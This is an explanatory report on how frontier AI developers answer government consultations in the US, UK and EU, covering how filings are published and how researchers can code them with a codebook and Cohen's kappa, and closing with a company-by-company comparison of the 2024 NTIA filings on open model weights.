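# What AI companies tell governments: comparing frontier developers' consultation filings

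## Government consultations and the AI companies that answer them

A government consultation is a formal call for written views on a policy that the government has not yet settled. An agency or ministry publishes a paper, usually with numbered questions, and sets a closing date for replies. US agencies issue a "request for comment" or a "request for information", the UK government holds consultations and calls for evidence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, runs "multi-stakeholder" and "targeted" consultations. All of these count as consultations here. The body that runs a consultation is its venue, and a written reply from a person or organisation is a filing.

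Governments have used consultations to prepare much of their AI policy since 2023. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are among those that respond. Their filings let researchers and journalists compare what rival companies asked of one government in the same few weeks, and what one company asked of several governments.

### Who may answer, and what the government owes them

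Anyone can usually respond to a government consultation. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked in February 2025 what its planned AI Action Plan should contain, it invited replies from academics, industry groups, companies, state, local and tribal governments and "any other interested parties", according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and posted the replies. On *AI regulation* (2023), the official page for a consultation on AI rules, the UK government welcomed views from businesses, regulators, academics and trade associations, but anyone with an interest could respond. The European Commission specifically invites model developers. Its 2024 form, which the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis put online as *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), asked for submissions "particularly" from a list of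 groups that included providers of general-purpose models.

What a government must do with the responses depends on the country and on the kind of paper it published. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, an agency that proposes a binding rule must consider the comments it receives, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency ignored a serious objection. The American consultations discussed here proposed no rule, so that duty didn't apply, and respondents could rely only on what the agency said it would do with their comments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, said in its 2023 notice that it would draw on the comments and "other public engagements" in drafting a report on AI accountability (NTIA 2023). A year later it asked about open weights, which are model parameters that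 a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. NTIA (2024) said the replies would help inform a report to the President.

British courts expect a public body that consults to consider the answers conscientiously before it decides, and they have quashed decisions where it did not. The UK government's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised that officials would take the responses into account and publish their approach afterwards. The European Commission was more guarded when it consulted on guidelines for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), its AI Office described the responses as "important input" and added that the paper did not prejudge the Commission's final decision.

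Governments can consider a consultation response without agreeing with it, as two British cases illustrate. In 2023 UK officials asked whether the amount of computing power behind a model could help decide which models to regulate. Half of the respondents thought it an inadequate proxy. In its formal response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government acknowledged the objection but still said that initial thresholds could combine computing power with capability tests. Ministers did change their position after the copyright consultation. The government had preferred a new exception to copyright, under which developers could train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reported that 3% of those who used the online survey supported this option and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases.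 Ministers dropped the preference in the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They cited the strong views in the responses, but also gaps in the evidence and a fast-changing market, so it is hard to say how much of the change the responses caused. Most technology companies that responded, including AI developers, had favoured some kind of exception.

### Why a filing is useful evidence

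Companies express their views on AI policy in interviews, blog posts, conference speeches, testimony and private meetings. Consultation filings have some advantages over these for comparing companies.

A consultation filing is dated, and a shared deadline means that companies file within the same few weeks. Differences between two companies' filings are then less likely to come from events that happened in between. A filing is also an official document, submitted in the company's name. It is fair to assume that policy and legal staff have reviewed the wording, which nobody can assume of an answer in a podcast. The company also knows who will read it. A filing to OSTP in March 2025 went to officials who were about to write a plan for a president who had already ordered them to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

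Filings are also limited as evidence because they are advocacy. A filing shows what the company wanted a particular reader to do, but not whether its leaders believe every reason they give. Companies give governments their views in meetings as well. During the white paper consultation, the UK government held 19 roundtables and 28 bilateral meetings alongside the written exercise, and summarised the roundtables without attributing views to named companies.

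Filings are often public, but this depends heavily on the venue. US practice is the most open. NTIA posts comments on Regulations.gov, the federal website where each consultation has a docket, an official file containing the notice and the comments on it. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report from the 2023 inquiry, also links to an index that matches commenters' names to comment numbers. NITRD removed duplicates and proprietary or sensitive material from the Action Plan responses, then posted them on its website in a table that readers can filter by type of respondent.

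The British government published no individual responses to the two consultations covered here. For the white paper, it released a summary and the names of 207 people and organisations that had used the online survey and agreed to its privacy terms. The list includes Microsoft and the smaller AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, but not OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. Those four may still have responded, because 150 of the 359 submissions that officials analysed came by email and the government named none of the senders. The summary is also imprecise about numbers. In it, "some" means a tenth to a fifth of respondents. The official page for the copyright consultation, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, has the consultation paper and an assessment of the options, but not the replies.

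The European Commission announced that it would publish only a summary of the 2024 responses, based on aggregated data and without direct quotation (announcement reprinted by the news service IEU Monitoring, 2024). In January 2025 Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center requested all the submissions under the EU's access-to-documents regulation. Gorwa pointed out that every respondent had accepted that contributions "may be made publicly available" (*Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, on AskTheEU, a website for such requests). The Commission missed its deadlines of 29 January and 19 February, and Gorwa then narrowed the request to the 22 documents from providers of general-purpose models. Officials eventually sent two messages, with 5 and 14 attachments, but AskTheEU does not show whether these contained the filings.

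Respondents can publish their own filings, as Homo Digitalis did. For the European and British consultations, this is often the only way a company's text reaches the public, so the company decides whether anyone can compare it with other filings.

### The consultations

The table lists the consultations that matter most for comparing frontier developers. The figures are the venues' own.

| Subject | Venue and dates | Responses | Did the venue publish individual responses? |
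|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation white paper (the government's proposals for a regulatory framework) | UK government, 29 March to 21 June 2023 | UK government: 409 received, 359 after cleaning | No; a summary and 207 names |
| AI accountability: audits, assessments and certification | NTIA, 13 April to 12 June 2023 | NTIA: over 1,440 unique comments | Yes, on Regulations.gov |
| Open model weights | NTIA, opened February 2024 | NTIA: 332 | Yes, on Regulations.gov |
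| General-purpose AI: code of practice and training-data summaries | European Commission (AI Office), closed 18 September 2024 | Almost 430 | No; IEU Monitoring: aggregated summary only |
| Copyright and AI | UK government (science and culture departments, Intellectual Property Office), 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | UK government: 11,520 | No; totals and themes |
| AI Action Plan | OSTP, through NITRD and the National Science Foundation, 6 February to 15 March 2025 | NITRD: 10,068 posted | Yes, on the NITRD website |
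| Guidelines on general-purpose AI models | European Commission (AI Office), 22 April to 22 May 2025 | "Hundreds of stakeholders" | None on the official announcement page |

The count for the 2024 European consultation comes from the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), a press release published six days after the deadline. The Commission has given no exact number for the consultation on the 2025 guidelines. Its announcement of that consultation, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), stated that the guidelines would be non-binding and would set out how the Commission, as the enforcer, interprets the law.

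These totals were counted in different ways, and a larger one does not mean a richer set of company views. NITRD counted replies after removing duplicates. The British copyright total includes more than 3,000 replies based on template letters or survey answers that campaigning organisations and individuals had handed out. About 80 officials read the British replies without AI or other automated tools, because the government had promised that a human would read every one. An NTIA employee likewise read every comment on accountability. About 1,250 of those comments came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing for them. Industry, including trade associations, accounted for roughly 48% of the smaller group, or about 84 filings. Model providers submitted 22 documents to the 2024 European consultation, about one in twenty of the total.

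Frontier developers submit so few of the hundreds or thousands of filings in any one consultation that one person could read theirs in a day or two. The comparison of venues later in this report covers how a consultation's design affects who responds.

### The companies and what they sell

Six companies respond to these consultations repeatedly. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earns money from subscriptions and from selling businesses access to models whose weights it mostly keeps private. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models in the same way and does not publish their weights. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models, publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma, and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. Microsoft rents out computing power through its Azure service, sells OpenAI's models on it and owns a stake in OpenAI. Meta earns most of its money from advertising,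 and its Llama models made it the largest American publisher of open weights in 2024 and 2025. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, sells access to its Grok models and has published the weights of some older versions. Amazon is close to this group because it rents out more computing power than any other company, is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers.

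These interests suggest what to expect in the filings. In 2024, restrictions on open weights would have taken away a central part of Meta's AI strategy but would not have directly harmed Anthropic. Cloud providers gain when more firms build and run AI, whoever makes the models, so they have reason to care about electricity supply and export rules. All six companies train on very large collections of text and images, and stand to lose if copyright law requires a licence for each work.

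A company's commercial interest in a policy does not establish why it supports that policy. Anthropic's staff may favour controls on powerful models because they fear misuse, and the controls may also hurt a competitor. A filing alone is not enough to tell the two motives apart. Microsoft's and Google's positions are even harder to predict from their interests, since both companies sell closed models and also earn cloud revenue from customers who run open ones. Knowing a company's interests is most useful when it asks for something that would cost it money.

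### Trade bodies as a second voice

Companies also answer consultations through associations that file in their own name. The Frontier Model Forum, the association closest to the frontier developers, is an industry-supported non-profit that works to manage severe risks from advanced AI, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. It answered the Action Plan request on 14 March 2025, the day before the deadline. Its filing lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not xAI (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

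The Forum asked the government to fund the science of measuring AI risks, work with foreign testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and keep testing models for national security risks. It left out copyright, export controls and state AI laws. The topics it covered fit its purpose and are ones that six competitors can agree on. The members' separate filings cover a much wider range of requests and focus less on safety, but the Forum's filing shows that all six supported government testing, at least through a body they belong to.

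The filing ends with a statement that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution". A government plan can therefore use sentences from such a filing without crediting it, so anyone tracing a company's influence has to look for similar wording.

Filings from larger associations are weak evidence of what any one frontier developer wants, because they may have to suit members with opposing interests. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) answered both the NTIA accountability inquiry and the Commission's 2024 consultation. To NTIA, SIIA (2023) argued that government should match accountability rules to the risk of each system. Its submission to the Commission, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024), describes SIIA as representing nearly 400 companies, in fields from academic publishing and education technology to software platforms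 and data analytics. Publishers and software platforms can want opposite things from copyright law. A filing from the Forum, which has six members and a single subject, is much closer to a joint statement.

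## Collecting the filings and coding what they say

Researchers can compare filings using content analysis, a social-science method for turning text into data that other people can check. The analyst first chooses the set of documents to study, called the corpus, and divides it into units such as paragraphs. At least two people then label the same units independently, following written rules called a codebook, and the analyst measures how closely they agree.

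Two careful studies of the same consultation may describe the same company differently if they gathered or labelled the texts differently, so it helps to know each study's methods.

### Finding the right copy

The most reliable copy of a filing is the one the government received. A researcher who searches only Regulations.gov will miss the Action Plan responses on NITRD's website, because the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) told respondents to reply by email or post.

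The White House and NITRD released the Action Plan responses on 24 April 2025, according to *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper about them (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). On 29 April a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, invited comments on a different document, the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. These comments did go through Regulations.gov, but officials said they would also consider responses already submitted for the Action Plan. One filing can therefore serve two consultations. A corpus should include it only once, under the consultation the company wrote it for, to avoid counting that company's views twice.

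Companies often post their filings on their own websites before the government releases them. When Biometric Update published *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*, officials had received more than 8,000 comments and released none, so the article could draw only on filings that respondents had published themselves. A comparison made this early leaves out any company that kept its filing private.

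A company's web page about its filing can differ from the filing, so it is not a substitute. In the ten-page document it sent to OSTP on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing its recommendations, Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". A coder who worked from the web page would record a firmer forecast than the one the government received.

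Even full copies need checking against each other. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". In the copy on Anthropic's website, the wording is "significantly harm the entire export control regime". Either the quotation is inexact or the two copies differ, and checking NITRD's copy would show which. Researchers can avoid this doubt by saving every version they find, with its source and date.

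Official copies may also be incomplete. Law or policy may protect confidential business information, personal data and copyrighted work from publication, according to a memo on the website of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Agencies often ask submitters to mark confidential business information, and sometimes to remove it. This is less of a problem for the Action Plan, because the National Science Foundation required each respondent to state that the document contained no confidential information and was approved for public release.

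### Deciding who is speaking

A filing counts as a company's own only if the company submitted it in its name, which excludes employees' personal comments. Carvão and colleagues found one such comment, by a Microsoft engineer, among the Action Plan responses. They first sorted it under "Big Tech" but moved it to "Civil Society" because it gave the engineer's personal opinion. Including it here would have counted Microsoft twice in a comparison of only a few companies.

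The same study reclassified a comment from a non-profit made up of technology companies. Filings from trade bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum's response to the Action Plan request, need the same treatment. Adding a trade body's requests to each member's total would make rivals look more alike than they do in their own filings. A letter that several companies sign raises the same problem, and the simplest solution is to code it once, as a joint filing.

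Subsidiaries are harder to code. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence commenters cite to US agencies, merged each subsidiary with its parent, so that "Google LLC", "Google Inc." and DeepMind became one organisation. This prevents one corporate group from appearing as several commenters. But a researcher comparing positions should also record which unit wrote each filing, since a research laboratory and its parent company may stress different things.

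The name on a comment may also be false. US agencies don't have to collect or verify commenters' identities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 5% to 30% said they had not made the comment, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021). Those comments concerned proposed rules, and GAO did not study corporate filings separately. A long filing on company letterhead is much less likely to be fake, but checking for a matching copy on the company's website is an easy way to make sure.

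### Attachments, duplicates and missing filings

Tran and colleagues built their corpus from 40 AI-related dockets at ten federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments, including 146 unpublished ones requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and kept 2,664. Several of their rules work well for thousands of comments but badly for a comparison of six companies.

They dropped comment files shorter than two pages, which removed 10,452 comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals. This lost little for their purpose of counting citations, but a one-page letter from a frontier developer would be worth keeping, because the company chose to respond and to write so little. They also excluded dockets that had not led to a published government response. A company comparison doesn't need that rule, since a filing shows what the company wanted whether or not the agency acted.

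Where a submission had several attachments, Tran and colleagues kept only the first, after reading all 165 such submissions and finding that the later files were mostly duplicates or supporting material, such as research papers and news articles. A researcher with six filings can open every attachment. An annex the company wrote for the consultation belongs in the corpus, but a reprinted research paper usually doesn't. Including such papers would make a company that attaches a long technical report on model testing appear to care more about testing than one that links to the same kind of report in a footnote.

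Researchers also have to remove text the company didn't write. Some respondents copy each government question above their answer, and Tran and colleagues removed these questions before counting words. Otherwise, a company could seem to discuss "safety standards" only because the government's question mentioned them.

Duplicates are mainly a problem in mass campaigns. Agencies may post identical comments one by one, attach them all to a single comment or give only a total, and an earlier GAO report found that practice varied even within an agency. Tran and colleagues removed exact copies and pairs with a similarity score above 0.90, based on how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other. They looked for duplicates only within each docket. A researcher comparing companies should likewise keep passages that a company reuses in different consultations, because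 they show that it gave two governments the same message.

A table of results should separate "filed but silent on this topic" from "did not file" and "unknown". Carvão and colleagues note that Tesla did not respond to the Action Plan request. Their definition of Big Tech also names Apple and Nvidia, but the sixteen companies whose filings they placed in that group do not include Apple, Nvidia or xAI. It would be wrong to record any of these companies as having asked for nothing, because a company that didn't file may have made its case in meetings or through a trade body. When a government withholds individual responses, as the British government did, researchers often cannot tell whether a company filed. If five of six companies filed and three of them asked for a policy, reporting "three of six" wrongly counts the absent company as uninterested.

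### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the piece of text that receives a label. It can be a whole filing, a paragraph or a single ask, meaning one specific thing the company wants the government to do or not do.

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to label each response as a whole with up to two of six "worldviews", such as Accelerationist, Safety Advocate or National Security Hawk. This is a practical way to summarise 10,068 responses, but it gives the sixteen Big Tech filings at most 32 labels. In their own description of the filings, they place Meta in three groups (Accelerationist, Open AI Innovator and National Security Hawk), although the labelling scheme allowed only two. Document labels also can't show whether a company devoted one sentence or five pages to a subject.

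Coding by paragraph gives more detail, but the number of paragraphs depends on writing style. A company that writes in short paragraphs or bullet points produces more units than one that makes the same requests in long blocks of prose. Paragraphs are most useful for measuring how much space a company gives to a topic, especially if the researcher weights each one by its word count.

The single ask is the best unit for comparing what companies want, though it takes more judgement to identify. Counting only bulleted recommendations can miss asks made elsewhere in a filing. Anthropic's filing has 30 such bullets under six headings, and four concern the government's capacity to test AI models, but its only support for compulsory testing is in the paragraphs above the bullets.

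Coders also need a rule for separating one ask from the next. One of Anthropic's bullets recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, develop national security evaluations for powerful models and a protocol for testing models systematically. That bullet could count as one ask or two. A workable rule is to count one government action on one subject as one ask, which makes two here. Applying the same rule to every company matters more than which rule coders choose.

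Tran and colleagues' results suggest that finding the units to code can be harder than labelling them. Four of the researchers marked 153 passages where six comments cited evidence. They agreed perfectly on the type of passage (a kappa of 1.00, on a scale explained below) but less well on its location (0.71). Citations usually come with a link or a footnote number, but asks have no such marker, so agreement on where they begin and end may well be lower.

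Klaus Krippendorff's standard textbook *Content Analysis* also distinguishes between the unit a coder labels and the surrounding text the coder may read to interpret it. For company filings, the surrounding paragraph is usually enough. A larger context makes the coding less consistent, because coders start to label the ask according to what they know about the company.

Researchers can count a company's requests on a topic or calculate the topic's share of all its requests. Reporting both helps readers see whether a falling share means that the company has dropped requests. Suppose a company makes five requests about testing among 20 in one year, and the same five among 40 the next year because it has added 20 about electricity. The share about testing has halved from 25% to 12.5%, though the company has withdrawn nothing. Page limits can also affect the counts. The Action Plan request allowed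 at most 15 pages, so a company that filled them may have left out topics for lack of room. Anthropic used ten, so the limit did not force it to omit anything.

### Four labels for each passage

A codebook for company filings needs at least four labels. The table shows how they apply to the sentence in which Anthropic supports compulsory testing.

| Label | What the coder records | Possible values | Anthropic's testing request |
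|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject of the policy | A fixed list, for example testing, export controls, energy, copyright, state laws | Testing |
| Stance | Whether the company favours the policy | Support, oppose, mixed | Support |
| Strength | How far the company wants the government to bind developers | Binding rule, conditional rule, voluntary measure, opposition | Conditional rule |
| Frame | The reason the company gives | For example national security, competition with China, economic growth, public safety | National security |

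The list of topics has to be the same for every consultation, or differences between venues will reflect the researcher's categories. The National Science Foundation suggested 20 topics to respondents, from "hardware and chips" to "export controls". These are a convenient start, but they reflect what one administration wanted to hear about. Only one, "technical and safety standards", includes the word "safety", and none is specifically about state laws. Reading a few filings from several venues before fixing the list helps fill these gaps. Using trade bodies' filings for this trial run leaves all the frontier developers' own filings for the main study.

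The codebook records stance and strength separately because a company can favour testing but oppose any law that requires it. If the codebook recorded only stance, that company would look the same as one that wanted a legal duty. A binding rule is a duty that the company wants the government to impose unconditionally, while a conditional rule would apply only if some event occurred or some fact proved true. Voluntary measures include standards that companies may choose to follow and agreements they may choose to sign. Opposition means that the company asks the government not to make a rule, or to remove one. Many requests, such as more money for an agency, would impose no duty on developers. Coders should mark the strength of these requests as "not applicable" so that they don't inflate the count of voluntary measures.

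Some requests fit two values. A company that asks for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, supports one rule in order to remove others. If the company describes the federal rule it wants, the coder can record two asks, one opposing state laws and one supporting the federal rule. If it only wants the state laws removed, the coder records one ask with opposition as its strength.

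The frame is the reason the company gives, even if the coder suspects another motive. When a passage contains several reasons, the codebook can allow more than one frame per ask or require coders to choose the reason nearest to the request. Both rules are defensible, but the first will produce more frames per company, so studies that use different rules can't be compared directly.

Coders can also confuse topic with frame, most often with safety and national security. A request to test models for their ability to help build biological weapons fits both. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, separate "safety & security" from "national security" but score each AI policy on both, along with civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. They accept that any such framework contains value judgements and argue that these should be visible, documented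 and open to challenge. For company filings, that means publishing the codebook and every coded passage, so that readers who disagree with a label can change it and recalculate the results.

### Coding Anthropic's testing request

Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". It added that the government must first have the capacity to generate such evidence and deliberate about it.

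The topic is testing and the frame is national security. The word "required" suggests a binding rule, but the request depends on evidence that the government could not yet gather, so the correct code for strength is "conditional rule". Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as "advocating for mandatory model evaluations", although they quote the sentence with its condition shortly afterwards. A reader who saw only the description would think that Anthropic wanted the requirement immediately.

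The sentence also has a footnote linking to an earlier Anthropic post, "The case for targeted regulation". Coders should label only what the company wrote in the filing and record the footnote separately. Officials may never have opened the link, and coding linked material would favour companies that have published more.

A search for the word "safety" would miss the sentence with the request that matters most for a study of safety regulation. In this filing, the word appears only in the names of the AI Safety Institute (which was the US government's testing body), its British counterpart and the *International AI Safety Report*.

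Word searches remain attractive because they take little effort and anyone can repeat them. Grimmer and Stewart, in *Text as Data* (2017), a guide to automated text analysis for political scientists, say that such methods greatly reduce the cost of studying large collections, but are "no substitute for careful thought". They also warn that a word list made for one field can produce serious errors in another. Similar errors can arise in company filings when vocabulary changes over time. If companies start to write "security" where they used to write "safety", a count of "safety" will fall even if their requests stay the same. Changes in published word counts of company filings may therefore reflect changes in vocabulary.

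### Narrow and broad safety content

Safety content means passages on measuring, preventing or responding to severe harm from advanced AI, whether or not the word "safety" appears. This definition can still be applied narrowly or broadly.

The narrow version covers catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The broad version adds testing, model security (protecting model weights from theft) and misuse by criminals or hostile states. One argument for the narrow version is that it isolates the concerns that separate AI safety from ordinary computer security. The argument for the broad version is that testing and security are the practical means of preventing catastrophes, and that companies often ask for them without describing the catastrophes they are meant to prevent.

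For example, Anthropic recommends that NIST write new cyber and physical security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI models. This counts as safety content under the broad definition, because stolen model weights could end up with people who would misuse them, but not under the narrow one, because the recommendation mentions neither catastrophe nor loss of control.

How many of Anthropic's 30 bullets count as safety content depends heavily on the definition. Under the broad definition, nine bullets (30%) count because they concern testing, model security or misuse. The number rises to twelve (40%) if a coder also includes three bullets on intelligence gathering and security clearances, which appear under the same heading as the security measures. Under the narrow definition, read strictly, at most one bullet counts.

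Even that one bullet may not count as narrow safety content. Anthropic recommended a study of the security requirements needed to "ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. "Control" could mean keeping such a model under human direction, which would count, or controlling who has access to it, which would not. The codebook can settle this by telling coders to count a passage as loss of control only if the company describes a system acting against its operators' wishes. This bullet would then fall outside the narrow definition.

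How the testing request is coded also depends on how much context coders may use. On its own, the request refers only to "critical national security risks". The sentence before it mentions biological weapons, which most coders would accept as a catastrophic harm. If coders may use the whole paragraph, the request counts as safety content under both definitions.

The definition of safety can affect which companies a study describes as safety-minded. In their instructions, Carvão and colleagues defined a Safety Advocate as one who prioritizes "minimizing long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI", which is close to the narrow definition. Yet in discussing the filings, they place Intel in this group with Anthropic because Intel recommended security features built into hardware and tools for tracing where components come from. Intel fits the broad definition much better than the narrow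 one. When a study reports that few companies mention safety, the first thing to check is which passages its coders would have counted. The best practice is to code the filings under both definitions and report both results, which takes little extra work once the passages have been separated.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same codebook and reach different labels, the results depend on who did the coding. Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders agree beyond chance. The percentage of passages that both coders labelled the same way is a misleading measure for rare labels. Both coders will leave a rare label off most passages, so they will agree nearly all the time even if they never apply it to the same passage.

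The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in "A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales" (1960). His measure is called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of passages on which the coders gave the same answer. pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each coder used the label just as often but without regard to the text. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

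Take an invented case in which two coders read 100 passages and mark those that mention catastrophic risk.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Coder A doesn't | 5 | 84 | 89 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The coders both mark 6 of the 100 passages and both leave 84 unmarked, so their observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.90. Each marks 11% of the passages. By chance, both would mark a passage 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.21% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 80.4%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49, which means the coders achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

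Of the 16 passages in the table that at least one coder marked as mentioning catastrophic risk, both coders marked only six. Yet each coder would report that 11% of the passages mention it. Two studies can therefore report the same percentage while counting largely different passages, so matching totals don't show that a label is reliable.

The same 90% agreement would be much better evidence of reliable coding if the label were common. If both coders marked the same 45 passages, neither marked another 45, and each marked five that the other didn't, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. If Coder A marked 11 of the 100 passages and Coder B marked none, they would agree on 89%, but kappa would be zero.

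Kappa has no natural threshold for good agreement. In "The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data" (1977), J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but said these divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff sets a stricter standard for his related measure, alpha, advising researchers to rely on results above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from results between 0.667 and 0.80. By either standard, a kappa of 0.49 is too low to support a claim that one company wrote slightly more about catastrophic risk than another.

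A small sample makes the estimate uncertain. With 100 passages and so few marks, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.79 for the invented case. Coding more passages would narrow the interval, but six filings about the size of Anthropic's might contain only 200 asks in total, so two people could code them all instead of extrapolating from a sample.

Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each label. An average over topic, stance, strength and frame can be high because coders agree on easy topics such as energy, even if they agree poorly on catastrophic risk. When a label scores badly, the coders can discuss the disputed passages, rewrite the rule and test it on passages they haven't yet seen. Agreement reached by discussing the disputed passages is useful for the final dataset, but it doesn't show that the rule works. The same test applies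 when one of the coders is a language model.

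## The 2024 filings on open model weights, compared by company

In early 2024 the US government asked for public comment on open model weights. Frontier developers had conflicting commercial interests in the issue, so their filings can be used to test how closely a company's requests match its interests.

### What NTIA asked

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and then report to the President. NTIA's notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February and gave respondents until 27 March to comment.

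The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Google's open Gemma models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, were too small to meet this definition. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion, so a rule that used the definition might have covered it.

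The notice asked 52 questions, made up of nine numbered questions, 39 lettered sub-questions and four more beneath those. *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a 2025 study of the inquiry by Susan Aaronson of George Washington University, gives the same total. The questions ranged from the meaning of "open" to whether websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that fail safety standards. NTIA did not require anyone to answer all of them.

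### Marginal risk

Many of the filings turn on marginal risk, which is the extra risk that open weights create compared with what would exist without them:

marginal risk = risk with the weights public − risk without them

Suppose criminals using existing tools succeed with 100 of every 1,000 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords. If a newly published model raises that to 102, its marginal risk is two more successes per 1,000 emails, even if criminals use it to write all of them.

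How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. The comparison could be with existing technology, such as search engines and textbooks, with a closed model that runs on the developer's servers and that customers use through an API (application programming interface), or with the open models already in circulation. Compared with existing open models, almost any new release adds little risk, but a long series of releases could add a great deal in total.

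NTIA asked respondents to compare the security risks of open weights with those of closed models and of other software. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), from a university institute for AI research, urged policymakers to consider marginal risk. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had already accepted the idea in a speech on 21 March, quoted by Aaronson, in which he said that NTIA had "already learned" the importance of marginal risks and benefits. A company that filed six days later could have known that NTIA favoured the concept, so its use of the term is weak evidence of what it believed.

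### Which companies filed

OpenAI (2024), Meta (2024), Microsoft (2024) and Google (*Response to Request for Comment*, 2024) all filed comments. GitHub (2024), the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, sent a separate comment, as did Hugging Face (2024), which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models.

No filing from Anthropic is known, though it may have submitted one. Anthropic is not in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a list of notable comments compiled by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. But the list also omits OpenAI, which did file. Whether xAI filed is also unknown.

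The table uses the labels for topic, strength and so on from the codebook described earlier. Its entries for Microsoft rely on passages quoted in Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework*, a trade-press report, and on the Open Source Initiative's summary. The entries for Hugging Face rely mainly on the same summary. An argument may be missing for these two companies only because nobody quoted it.

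| Company | Topics stressed | View of marginal risk | Evidence offered | Main asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gradual release, testing, society's resilience to misuse | Not significant for GPT-4; uncertain for future models | Its own releases since 2019; state hackers it cut off; a biological-risk study | Help develop risk tests; keep policy flexible; expect no catastrophic-risk assessments of cheaper models | Voluntary |
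| Google | Degrees of openness, testing, security, liability | Acceptable for many current models; possibly too high for some future ones | Tests of Gemma; its open-source record; published research | Set risk thresholds; place liability near the end user; fund research; avoid early restrictions | Voluntary now, conditional for future models |
| Meta | US leadership, benefits of openness, weaknesses of closed models | Low; openness generally makes models safer | Experience with Llama 2; leaks and theft; history of encryption controls | Agree common standards; pass a federal AI law; minimise limits on open release | Voluntary standards; opposition to limits; a federal law with unspecified duties |
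| Microsoft | Definitions, health of the open-source ecosystem | Not reported | Not reported | Define terms clearly; use risk-based frameworks | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | No known filing | – | – | – | – |
| Hugging Face | Competition, innovation, public understanding of AI | Not reported | Experience as an open platform | Set best-practice standards; build in safety during development and deployment | Not reported |

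### How much protection a closed model gives

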